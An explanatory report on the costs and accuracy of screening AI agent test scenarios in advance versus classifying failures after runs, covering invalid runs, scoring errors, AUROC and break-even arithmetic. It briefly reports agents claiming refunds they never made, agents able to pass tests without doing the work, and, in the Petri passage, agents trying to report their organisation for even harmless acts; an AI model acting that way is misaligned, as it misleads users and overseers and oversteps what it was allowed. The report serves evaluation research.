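# Predicting failures before agent tests run or finding them afterwards: costs, benefits and when each is appropriate

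## What is the difference between predicting an agent's failures and finding them afterwards?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. Companies use agents to write software, book travel and answer customers. Before giving an agent real work, they test it on invented tasks in a simulated environment. Safety researchers use similar tests to find out whether an agent deceives people or does damage when it has the chance. These tests are slow and expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that running a leading model once through one set of tasks costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. A fault in the test can also make the result worthless.

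Testers can try to predict what will fail or prove useless from the test case or the first steps of an attempt, or they can run everything and identify the failures afterwards. Prediction takes little compute, but it relies on partial evidence, whereas finding failures afterwards draws on the full record of what the agent did. Testers have to run the tests first to get that record.

### One scenario from draft to report

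Suppose a shop wants to know whether its customer-service agent follows the refund policy. The shop refunds money for up to thirty days after a sale and gives store credit for up to sixty. A tester drafts a scenario, which is a single test case made up of a task or situation, its environment and the rule for judging the result. In the scenario, a customer who bought an $80 kettle forty days ago wants the money back on her card and will push for it.

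The draft needs a character and a goal for the customer, a database of accounts and orders, and tools for looking up an order, paying a refund or issuing credit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists similar parts for τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tests in which a second language model plays the customer. The judging rule for the kettle is that the database must end up with an $80 store credit and no card refund. The rule checks the database rather than the conversation because an agent can say it made a booking or a refund when it didn't. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction between the transcript and the outcome.

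Before the run, the tester can screen scenarios by accepting, rejecting or ranking them without executing the agent on them. With little compute, the tester can confirm that a scripted correct solution passes and that doing nothing fails. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds agent tests and diagnoses the failures, applies both checks. In the kettle example, the do-nothing check would catch a test that only forbade a card refund, because an agent that never answered the customer would pass it.

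The agent then starts a run, which is one execution of one agent on one scenario. The run's trajectory is the step-by-step record of every message, tool call and tool result. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers usually run each scenario several times.

During the run, a person or a program can monitor the agent's steps. Once the agent has paid $80 to the customer's card, the result looks settled, and the tester can end the run there, which is called early stopping. Shi and colleagues do this with two small classifiers trained on other agents' past runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. When either classifier's confidence passes a threshold, their system halts the run and records the predicted result in place of the real one. The tester might instead intervene by undoing the payment or warning the agent about the thirty-day limit. The run then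 continues, but the steps after the intervention are evidence about the agent and the correction together.

After the run, the tester applies the judging rule and often uses a judge, a language model that reads a trajectory and scores or labels it. Post-hoc classification sorts finished runs by whether, how and why they failed. For example, the agent may have paid the card refund because it miscounted the days or gave in to pressure, or the run may have become repetitive before the agent decided. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) sorted failed customer-service runs this way, using a language model to assign each failure to the agent, the user or the environment. They refined the categories over three batches of 100 runs that researchers reviewed, and the last batch needed one correction. Once the runs are labelled, the tester can write the report.

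### When the agent fails and when the test fails

The store credit could be missing from the database for two reasons. The agent may have broken the policy, which is an agent failure and probably what the tester was looking for. Or the simulated customer may have agreed to the credit and then ended the conversation before the agent could issue it. That is an invalid run, which gives no reliable information about the agent because the scenario, the simulator or the test software was at fault.

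Simulated customers can make errors that ruin a test run. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, includes a manual analysis of 20 simulator errors in its shop tests. In three, the customer ended the conversation too early. In four, it left out a required condition, such as asking for another version if the desired colour was out of stock. These two groups included most of the errors that could ruin a run. The other 13, mainly breaches of the turn-taking rules, were usually harmless. Simulated environments can also go wrong. In *OccuBench* (2026), a set of professional tasks in which a language model simulates the workplace, one simulator invented hospital rooms, dropped a database specialist from a staff list and enforced a rule that was not in the specification. Each time, the agent was marked as failing even though its strategy was correct.

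The number of failures of this kind varies widely. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, used a model to judge whether the agent, the simulated customer or the evaluation software caused each failed run. With the open model GLM-5.2 as the agent, 63 of 342 shop runs failed, and the judge attributed only 23 of them to the agent. In a machine-translated version without adapted names and addresses, manual review of the translation or repairs to faulty tasks, the judge attributed 54 of 86 failures to the evaluation software, mainly because the tool descriptions were in Japanese while the tools still required English. The exact split is uncertain because a single model assigned these labels. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports a much lower figure for English. Human annotators found only 4 of 194 runs in which the simulated customer made an error that could cause even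 a correct agent to fail. Yano and colleagues suspect that their simulated customer follows its instructions less faithfully in Japanese.

It makes sense to discard invalid runs, but discarding the agent's failures makes its success rate useless. Suppose the agent meets the kettle customer 100 times. It handles 70 runs correctly and wrongly pays the card refund in 20. The other 10 are invalid because the customer leaves too soon. Discarding those 10 leaves 70 successes in 90 runs, or 78 percent, which is a fair estimate provided the early exits had nothing to do with the agent's behavior. Discarding the 20 failures as well would raise the success rate to 100 percent.

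The scoring in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, contained a version of this mistake. When an agent returned an empty message or a malformed tool call, the software treated it as an infrastructure error, retried up to three times and left the run out of the score if the error persisted. Yano and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty responses and still scored 93.3 percent. Its score fell to 28.7 percent when they counted empty and malformed outputs as failures. Strong models rarely make such errors and their scores hardly changed, so the rule also distorted comparisons between models.

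Retrying runs can do the same harm as discarding them. An agent that handles the kettle correctly half of the time will appear to succeed 87.5 percent of the time if the software allows three attempts and keeps the best. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) therefore retries a run only after a fault such as a dropped connection, never after a poor answer when the environment was working, and reports results with and without the retries.

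All of this evidence concerns whether agents complete tasks, but it is a small step to infer that safety tests are open to the same distortion. If an agent deletes the shop's database and the test software crashes as a result, a rule that drops crashed runs will remove the agent's most destructive action from the results.

Keeping invalid runs in the count causes the opposite error. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. The grading rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. Anthropic reports a score of 95 percent after repairs, although part of the gain came from using less restrictive software around the model.

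When every run fails, it can be hard to tell whether the task is broken or the agents have a real weakness. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts, the task is most often broken, and Trashchenkov found a hidden bug in an evaluator by following up unanimous failures. But when Huang and colleagues audited nine environments in which every tested agent had failed, the reference solution passed in all nine. Unanimous failure is therefore a good reason to read the trajectories but a poor one to delete the scenario, since the agents may all share a weakness, such as giving in to a customer who insists.

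### Two aims of screening

Some testers screen out scenarios that would reveal nothing about the agent if run, such as those with no possible solution or with a judging rule that does not match the instructions. Huang and colleagues did this over 1,451 rounds of test building. Execution checks removed 349 candidates, and a separate reviewing agent that read the instructions and the checking code removed 638 more, most often because an agent could pass without doing the work.

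Other testers screen scenarios by predicting whether the agent will fail in each one, and they treat a high predicted risk as a reason to run that scenario first.

The two aims need different predictors and can conflict. An impossible scenario fails every time, so a tester who ranks drafts only by their chance of failure will put the broken ones at the top. It makes sense to reject broken scenarios before ranking the rest, as Huang and colleagues do. Rejecting a scenario because the agent will probably fail it is a worse error. This repeats the τ-bench mistake before the test runs, and leaves no trajectory from which anyone could discover the mistake. Screening out a scenario that would have been useful is called a false rejection.

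### How to measure a predictor

A predictor of agent failure can raise a false alarm, by flagging a run that goes on to succeed, or miss a failure, by not flagging a run that goes on to fail. If the tester stops flagged runs, a false alarm becomes a false abort, which ends a run that would have succeeded.

Most predictors give a score, and the tester decides how high it must be to flag a run. Here are six invented runs of the shop's agent, ranked by predicted risk.

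| Run | Predicted risk of failure | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Failed |
| B | 0.8 | Succeeded |
| C | 0.6 | Failed |
| D | 0.5 | Failed |
| E | 0.3 | Succeeded |
| F | 0.1 | Succeeded |

With the threshold at 0.85, the tester flags only run A, which avoids false alarms but misses C and D. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches C and D but also flags B, which is a false alarm. No threshold avoids both errors, because B succeeded despite scoring higher than C and D.

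When researchers want a single figure that does not depend on the threshold, they usually use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. The three failed and three successful runs in the table form nine failed-successful pairs. The failed run has the higher score in all except C against B and D against B, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

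AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a predictor can rank runs well even if the runs it rates at 90 percent risk fail at a very different rate. AUROC also doesn't show where to set the threshold or how harmful a false abort would be, and it depends on which runs are paired for comparison. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, note that published predictors often reach 0.85 to 0.94 on runs pooled from many tasks, but can score much lower on within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of one task by one model. Invalid runs can also inflate a predictor's score if they are counted as failures, because the predictor then gets credit for recognising broken scenarios.

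### What the test is for

Whether a false alarm or a miss does more harm depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators settle the purpose first because it "shapes every decision that follows". The guidance mainly covers tests simpler than agent tests, but the Network expects many of its practices to apply to agents too.

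To estimate how often its agent fails, the shop needs scenarios that resemble its real customers' requests, and it has to count every agent failure. Choosing scenarios because they are predicted to be risky would make the estimate too high, and dropping the risky ones would make it too low.

Much safety testing instead aims to find new kinds of failure, so one confirmed example is useful however rare the failure is. In Petri, a tool built by Anthropic, an auditor model follows a short written instruction to probe the agent under test, playing the users and inventing the tool results. A judge then scores the transcripts and passes the most worrying to human readers. In a pilot with 111 instructions and 14 models, some agents tried to report apparent wrongdoing by the organisation they worked for. In a follow-up study of this behaviour, agents sometimes tried to report even harmless acts, such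 as pouring clean water into the ocean. A tester sampling ordinary office tasks would have been unlikely to find this.

To find the cause of a failure, a tester needs a failed run and variations on it. If the agent seems to have yielded to pressure over the kettle, the tester can write a scenario in which an equally stubborn customer has a train ticket instead, and see whether the agent yields again. Huang and colleagues automate this step and call the new scenarios siblings.

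A test may also help a team decide whether to release an agent, and an average score can mislead them. The shop might accept an agent that is clumsy in one conversation out of ten but not one that occasionally refunds the wrong person. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes withholding a reliability certificate from any agent that fails a safety minimum, even if its average performance is high. Under this scheme, a new model version or an added tool can void the certificate, and the tester then has to rerun at least some of the scenarios.

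## When does screening scenarios cost less than running them all?

Screening costs money, so it saves money overall only if it prevents enough useless runs. The number it must prevent depends mainly on the cost of an agent run, which can vary by a factor of several hundred.

### The price of a run

The OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard, lists the cost of running recent models as agents on five sets of tasks. Shi and colleagues retrieved its June 2026 figures for three models, listed as Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each range below goes from the cheapest of the three to the most expensive.

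| Task set | What the agent does | Tasks | One pass | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes real software bugs | 500 | $715–935 | $1.43–1.87 |
| SWT-bench | Writes tests that reproduce bugs | 500 | $460–810 | $0.92–1.62 |
| Commit0 | Writes software libraries from scratch | 54 | $64–674 | $1.19–12.48 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need research and tools | 165 | $122–1,305 | $0.74–7.91 |
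| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs whose reports include images | 517 | $641–2,270 | $1.24–4.39 |

Every step of a run needs at least one call to the model, so long tasks tend to cost more. Cost also depends on the model, and the ranking of models by cost can change between benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive of the three on SWE-bench Verified and the cheapest on Commit0. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of only $225 for the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with GPT 5.2 Codex, or $0.45 each.

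Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found a much wider spread on another public record, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where a SWE-bench Verified task cost from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1, both now old models. Customer-service runs, which are closest to the kettle test, were cheaper. The median on the airline part of τ-bench was $0.44 per task, although the most expensive agent cost $3.61 per task.

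Screening saves more money when each run is expensive, and the price of a run can differ greatly between agents that perform about equally well. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. GPT-5.6-Luna completed 74.4 percent of the tasks at $0.51 each, and GPT-5.6-Sol completed 74.8 percent at $9.56 each. Screening out the same scenarios could therefore save almost twenty times as much with Sol as with Luna.

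*SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of an automated system for testing agents. The system writes a scenario, sets up the accounts and files, operates the agent through its screen and judges the result. Over 99 tests, it averaged about $0.73 and less than eight minutes per test. The average cost ranged from $0.20 for a human-resources chatbot to $1.58 for an agent that controls a desktop. These figures cover the tokens (the short pieces of text by which providers bill) that SpecOps used when running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They exclude the agent's own costs.

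### The price of judging

A rule that checks the shop's database costs almost nothing to apply, but the cost of a judge depends on how much it has to read. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports that using Claude Sonnet 5 to find the first wrong step cost 1 to 3 cents per task in October 2026. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) estimates that judging a coding trajectory of roughly 28,000 tokens costs about 7 cents at the prices of GPT-4o, an older model. Trajectories full of screenshots can cost more to judge. On OSWorld-Pro, judging one run cost between 3 and 82 cents, depending on the judge and how long it reasoned.

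More expensive judges were more accurate, with diminishing returns. The 3-cent judge agreed with human annotators 84 percent of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 91 percent for a 5-cent judge and 94 percent for the 82-cent judge. The 82-cent judge costs more than the run itself when the agent is GPT-5.6-Luna.

Human review costs far more. The annotators for OSWorld-Pro spent 5 to 20 hours on each task because they labelled every step. At an assumed $30 an hour, that comes to $150 to $600 per task. Checking only a refund might take four minutes, but even that would cost $2, more than a typical SWE-bench Verified run.

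### A break-even rule

The rule below is this report's own simplification, not a published result. Suppose that running and judging one scenario costs c, and screening one costs s. A share b of the draft scenarios is useless, for example because the task is impossible. The screen rejects a share h of the useless drafts and mistakenly rejects a share f of the good ones.

Without screening, the tester pays c for every draft and gets a usable result from a share 1 − b of them. Each usable result costs:

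c ÷ (1 − b)

With screening, the tester pays s for every draft and then c for each draft that passes. Two groups pass: the useless drafts that the screen missed, b × (1 − h), and the good ones that it kept, (1 − b) × (1 − f). Only the good ones give usable results, so each of those costs:

[s + c × (b × (1 − h) + (1 − b) × (1 − f))] ÷ [(1 − b) × (1 − f)]

Screening is worth its price when the second figure is below the first, which simplifies to:

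s < c × b × (h − f)

The product c × b is the average amount wasted on useless runs per draft. The difference h − f measures how well the screen separates useless drafts from good ones. If the screen rejects drafts at random, h and f are equal and the limit is zero. A tester who used such a screen would spend less in total, but only by getting fewer results.

Suppose a run costs $2, including judging, and 30 percent of drafts are useless. The screen catches 70 percent of the useless drafts and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones. The limit on the screen's cost is then $2 × 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.1), or $0.36 per scenario. The next table follows 100 drafts through a screen that costs $0.05 per scenario.

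| | Run everything | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of screening | $0 | $5 |
| Useless scenarios run | 30 | 9 |
| Good scenarios run | 70 | 63 |
| Cost of runs and judging | $200 | $144 |
| Total cost | $200 | $149 |
| Cost per usable result | $2.86 | $2.37 |

Screening lowers the cost per usable result by 17 percent. It also rejects seven good scenarios, so a tester who needs 70 results has to draft about 111 scenarios instead of 100. A human screener would struggle to stay within the 36-cent limit, which covers 43 seconds of work at $30 an hour.

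If only 2 percent of drafts are useless, the limit on the screen's cost falls to about 2 cents per draft. The 5-cent screen then raises the cost per usable result slightly, from $2.04 to $2.07. Better accuracy wouldn't help much, because even a perfect screen would be worth only 4 cents per draft. Making useless runs cheaper, for example by stopping them early, also lowers the limit.

Running each scenario several times raises the limit on what screening can cost, because the tester screens a scenario once but pays for every run. Five runs per scenario would raise the limit from $0.36 to $1.80. Bhardwaj (2026) calculates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs of each scenario. With 50 scenarios and an assumed price of $5 to $15 per run, checking one new version would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Most of the measured prices above are lower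 than this assumed price, and Bhardwaj's own 7,605 simpler runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each. Even at 3 cents per run, 100 runs would cost $3 per scenario and put the limit at 54 cents.

### The rule with measured values

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic values for the rule. Its system, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses an agent to look for faults in a task's instructions, environment and grading code. Auditing a task before any run costs $0.40 to $0.80. The system found major faults, which make a task practically unsolvable as written, in 686 of 3,337 agent tasks (20.6 percent).

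Some of those findings are wrong, and the audit misses other faults. When reviewers checked 56 major findings, they fully confirmed 73 percent. On two sets of scientific tasks with known faults, the audit found 62.5 percent of the faults in one set and 83.3 percent in the other. If 73 percent of the flagged tasks are faulty and the audit catches 70 percent of all faulty tasks, it would correctly flag about 15 of every 100 agent tasks and wrongly flag between 5 and 6. About 21 of the 100 would be faulty, and the audit would reject about 7 percent of the good ones.

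With these values, the limit is about 13 percent of the cost of running and judging a scenario. A $0.40 audit breaks even when that cost reaches about $3, and a $0.80 audit when it reaches about $6. The table applies the same assumptions to three well-known task sets.

| Task set | Tasks flagged | Cost per scenario at which the audit breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| All agent tasks audited | 686 of 3,337 | $3.00–5.90 |
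| Toolathlon (work with many software tools) | 44 of 108 | $1.90–3.70 |
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | 60 of 369 | $3.60–7.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21 of 500 | $13–27 |

These figures are rough, since the audit's accuracy probably varies between task sets. The assumed catch rate has little effect, as lowering it from 70 to 50 percent raises the break-even cost for all agent tasks by only about 7 percent. Precision matters more. The reviewers judged 91 percent of the findings at least partly right, and counting those as correct would lower the figures in the first row to about $2.20–4.40.

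A single pass over SWE-bench Verified costs $1.43 to $1.87 per task, which is far too little to justify the audit. Justifying it would take 8 to 19 passes over the same tasks, but Shi and colleagues note that one development cycle may involve dozens. The audit suits a team that keeps reusing its scenarios, but it is hard to justify for a team that writes a new set each time.

The fault rate of agent safety tests is less certain. Auto Benchmark Audit flagged 42.2 percent of 3,900 safety and alignment tasks, but many of those are not agent tests. It flagged only 8 of the 110 tasks in OS-Harm, which tests whether computer-operating agents do harm. Applying the rule to safety testing is therefore an inference, and a tester would first need to estimate the share of useless scenarios from a sample.

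### Costs the rule leaves out

Published costs are often incomplete. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate computers, leaves out the cost of hosting environments, renting model servers, setup and separate verification calls. *ResearchGym* (2026) estimates that one pass over its research tasks can cost over $300 in model fees and another $360 for GPU time. Including hosting and hardware raises the cost of each run, which favours screening. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that a reported budget may also omit rejected candidates and abandoned runs. Spending on rejected candidates counts against screening.

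The rule leaves out the cost of writing drafts. If each scenario costs d to write, the limit falls by f × d, because the tester has to replace the good drafts that the screen rejects. This makes little difference when a model writes scenarios for a few cents each. But Ahmed and colleagues note that the 369 tasks of OSWorld, the original desktop test, took more than 1,800 hours of human work, or about five hours each. At $30 an hour and with a 10 percent false-rejection rate, f × d is nearly $15, far more than the 36 cents in the example. When scenarios are this expensive to write, it makes more sense to have someone check and repair a flagged one than to discard it.

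Building the screen costs money too. In the worked example, a 5-cent screen leaves a margin of 31 cents per draft. If the screen cost $5,000 to build and check, the tester would have to screen about 16,000 drafts to recover the money. Trained predictors are cheap to use. The small model in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* scored the steps of 1,000 tasks for $0.06 to $0.73. But someone has to collect labelled examples and train such a model, and may have to repeat this when the agent or the scenarios change.

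Some runs are useless for reasons unrelated to the scenario. Ahmed and colleagues also tried test scripts written by a language model, which delivered the intended request to the agent in only 49.5 percent of tests. Reading the scenarios more carefully would not have prevented the failed deliveries. A tester who counts such runs in b has to lower h to match. The tester would do better to fix the test software.

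Screening can also speed up or delay the results. The 99 SpecOps tests took 12.5 hours in total, so rejecting 30 of them would save nearly four hours if the tests ran one after another, but much less if they ran in parallel. Waiting for a person to review several hundred drafts could easily take longer than the time saved.

The rule's most serious omission is that it treats all good scenarios as interchangeable. The tester can replace good scenarios with equally useful ones if the screen rejects them at random, but a screen is likely to keep making the same mistake. It might reject scenarios with very stubborn customers because they look unrealistic, and then reject their replacements for the same reason. This would bias the measured success rate and could hide a failure completely. In the worked example, screening a batch of 100 drafts saves about $31. If one batch in ten hides a failure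 that later costs the shop $1,000, the expected loss is $100 per batch, more than three times the saving. A screen can therefore lower the cost per result and still lose more money than it saves. In safety testing, the hidden failure could do far more damage.

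## How well can a failing test be picked out before it runs?

Predicting an agent's failures is harder than spotting a broken scenario, because whether a run fails depends on the agent as well as the scenario. Current predictors do better than chance over a large batch of scenarios, but they are often wrong about individual ones. Even a weak predictor can greatly increase the number of failures found in a fixed number of runs, but the failure rate in those runs will then overstate the rate across all the scenarios.

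### Searching with a model of past failures

One method is to train a surrogate model, a small and fast program that predicts the result of a run without running the agent. The method comes from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a task by trial and error. The agents trained this way don't use language, and their tasks include parking a simulated car and keeping a simulated robot on its feet. An agent attempts thousands of scenarios while learning, and testers can train the surrogate model on the log that records which ones it failed.

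Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, built a tool called Indago that works this way. They tried it on a parking task, a walking humanoid robot and a car on a track. A parking scenario is a list of 24 numbers that give the target space, the car's position and heading, and which of the 20 spaces are occupied. Indago finds scenarios worth running as follows:

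1. It drops the earliest part of the log, when the agent failed almost everywhere because it had learned very little.
2. It trains a small neural network to predict pass or fail from the numbers, with extra weight on failures because they are rare.
3. It takes a scenario that the agent failed in training and calculates which number has the most influence on the predicted risk.
4. It changes that number, keeps the version with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this for 5 to 30 seconds.
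5. It runs the agent on the final scenario to see whether it really fails.

The network was not very accurate. Its precision, the share of flagged scenarios in which the agent failed, was 24 percent for parking, 62 percent for the humanoid and 25 percent for driving. Its recall, the share of failing scenarios that it flagged, was 17, 48 and 12 percent respectively. The search still worked because a tester with a huge number of possible scenarios needs to find only a few of those that fail.

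| Failures in 100 scenarios | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Riskiest of many random scenarios | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, improving one scenario at a time | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, with a genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm keeps a population of scenarios and repeatedly combines and alters the riskiest. It found the most failures, but many were nearly identical. Biagiola and Tonella grouped similar failing scenarios and measured how evenly the failures were spread across the groups. The score is 0 percent when all failures fall into one group and 100 percent when every group has the same number. On parking, the genetic algorithm scored 2 percent and the one-at-a-time search scored 93 percent.

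After further training, the agents learned to solve all the failing scenarios, so the failures were real weaknesses rather than impossible tests. However, replaying the scenarios that the parking agent had failed in training exposed 31 failures, more than either version of Indago did. Replaying did worse than Indago on the humanoid, and it can't produce new scenarios.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried to improve both the search and the classifier. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (*The Pursuit of Diversity*, 2025) searched for scenarios that were risky and different from those already chosen. Their tool typically found 7 distinct kinds of parking failure, compared with Indago's 5, but fewer failures in total (10 compared with 14.5). A tester who wants to know what can go wrong would probably prefer the 7 kinds. Ramai (*XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement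 Learning Agents*, 2025) replaced Indago's network with a set of decision trees. On the parking task, this raised precision from 10 to 44 percent and AUROC from 0.69 to 0.82, but the search found only 18 percent more failures.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified two problems with the earlier results. First, some labels in the training logs were out of date, because the agent had failed a scenario early on and later learned to pass it, or the reverse. Rerunning the scenarios with the finished agents changed between 2 and 10 percent of the labels and lowered the failure rate on parking from 2.6 to 1.4 percent. Second, a search that starts from known failures can return those same failures, so *DreamTest* counted only failures that were not already in the log. Indago's network and genetic algorithm then found an average of 0.4 failures in 50 driving scenarios, compared with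 4.2 when the same network ranked a fresh pool of random scenarios.

With corrected labels, Indago's network had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 on the three tasks. On parking spaces that were never the agent's target in training, its AUROC fell to 0.43, worse than guessing. Xu and colleagues reached a higher AUROC, 0.80 to 0.83, by predicting how a run would unfold instead of only how it would end. Their model learns from the log how the agent acts and how the scene changes in response. For a new scenario, it generates several possible runs and averages their predicted risk. The best search with a group of ten such models found 14.5 new failures in 50 parking scenarios, compared with 11.2 for ten of Indago's networks and 0.5 for random choice. On the unfamiliar parking spaces, the AUROC of Xu and colleagues' model was only 0.63.

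It is uncertain how much of this applies to agents built on language models. Their scenarios contain text, databases and tools, which are harder to reduce to 24 numbers. A company that pays to use a language model also doesn't get the model's training log. It could instead train a surrogate on its own past test runs, although these go out of date as the agent changes.

### Estimating difficulty from other agents' results

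A tester without a training log can use other agents' results. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent has a 50 percent chance of passing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. An agent with ability 1 has an 88 percent chance of passing a task of difficulty −1 and a 12 percent chance of passing a task of difficulty 3. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which agents passed which tasks.

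A new task has no results from which to estimate its difficulty, so in *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predict the difficulty from the task's contents. A language model rates the task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easily someone could verify the solution. Another model turns the task into a long list of numbers that represent its content. A linear formula, fitted to tasks that agents have already attempted, predicts difficulty from the ratings and numbers. The predicted difficulty and the agent's known ability together give the agent's chance of success.

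Ge and colleagues tested the method on four sets of programming tasks. They compared it with a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate, and with an upper limit from a formula fitted to the actual results.

| AUROC on new tasks | Agent's average only | Predicted difficulty | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
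| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The best predictions on SWE-bench Verified used the existing code, the tests and a reference solution as well as the problem statement. Ratings based on the problem statement alone gave an AUROC of 0.786 on that benchmark and 0.710 on GSO, where they were no better than predictions that ignored the task. Scenario authors usually have the judging rule and a correct solution, so it makes sense to give both to the predictor.

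These results assume that agents have already attempted similar tasks from the same benchmark. When Ge and colleagues held out a whole benchmark, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and between 0.72 and 0.74 on GSO. They describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate. A team that writes a completely new kind of scenario also has no earlier attempts at similar tasks to predict from.

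Even the higher figures can partly reflect differences in agent strength rather than task difficulty. The two runs in an AUROC pair may come from different agents, and knowing which agent is stronger is often enough to order them correctly. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) demonstrates this with results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised it to 0.806, even though that average can't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark.

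Krsteski and Meyer measured how well a predictor orders the tasks within each benchmark by difficulty. They had a language model write out its reasoning about each task, then used five small models to measure how predictable each word of that reasoning was. They combined these measurements with other features, including the task's length and structure. The correlation between the predicted and actual order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.40 when the predictor had learned from other tasks in the same benchmark and 0.23 when the benchmark was new. In a separate comparison of prediction formulas, the same kind of formula picked the harder of two tasks about 68 percent of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60 percent on new ones, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

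The saving depends on how many runs the prediction replaces. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that their method uses 4% as many tokens as measuring difficulty with ten runs per task. On the same assumptions, it uses 40% as many tokens as a single run per task, although some of those tokens are used by small models, which are cheap per token.

A high difficulty score can also mean that the task is broken. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents often failed, which found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59 percent. One such task, whose description left out necessary information, had a success rate of 9 percent and was much harder than its text suggested. A formula fitted to pass-or-fail results counts these faults as ordinary difficulty, and a predictor trained on those results may learn to detect signs of broken tasks.

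### Choosing from the description alone

A tester may have no past results. Asgari and colleagues compared fourteen ways of choosing which tasks to run that don't use agents' results. They applied each one to ten benchmarks with published results for 12 to 101 agents each. They then checked how well running only 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tasks would have let a tester estimate an agent's success rate on the whole benchmark and find as many failures as possible.

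Besides random choice, seven strategies came from ordinary software testing and mostly select for variety or unusual features. Category Partition, the best of these for estimating the success rate, groups tasks by properties such as type, source, length and whether they include an error report, and takes one task from each group in turn. Six further strategies look for difficult tasks. One of them, which Asgari and colleagues call Factor-Based LLM-as-Judge, has a language model rate five kinds of difficulty from 1 to 4. For a software repair, these include how hard it is to locate the fault and how large the change must be. The tester runs the tasks with the highest combined ratings.

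The table gives median results across agents when the tester runs 20 percent of the tasks. Errors are in percentage points.

| Benchmark (tasks run) | Failures: random | Failures: rated hardest | Rate error: random | Rate error: Category Partition | Rate error: rated hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100) | 27.4 | 53.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 25.8 |
| USACO, competitive programming (62) | 37.2 | 53.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 29.3 |
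| τ-bench airline (10) | 5.9 | 8.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| GAIA (33) | 17.1 | 23.0 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 13.1 |
| Online-Mind2Web, web browsing (48) | 30.3 | 44.0 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 26.5 |

No strategy was best at both estimating the success rate and finding failures. Category Partition's estimates had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks, while strategies that used a model's difficulty ratings generally found the most failures. Random choice estimated the success rate significantly better than all six difficulty strategies. Picking tasks that about half of earlier agents passed, a strategy based on Ndzomga's work, also gave poor estimates, with an error of 12.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, though such tasks are useful for ranking agents.

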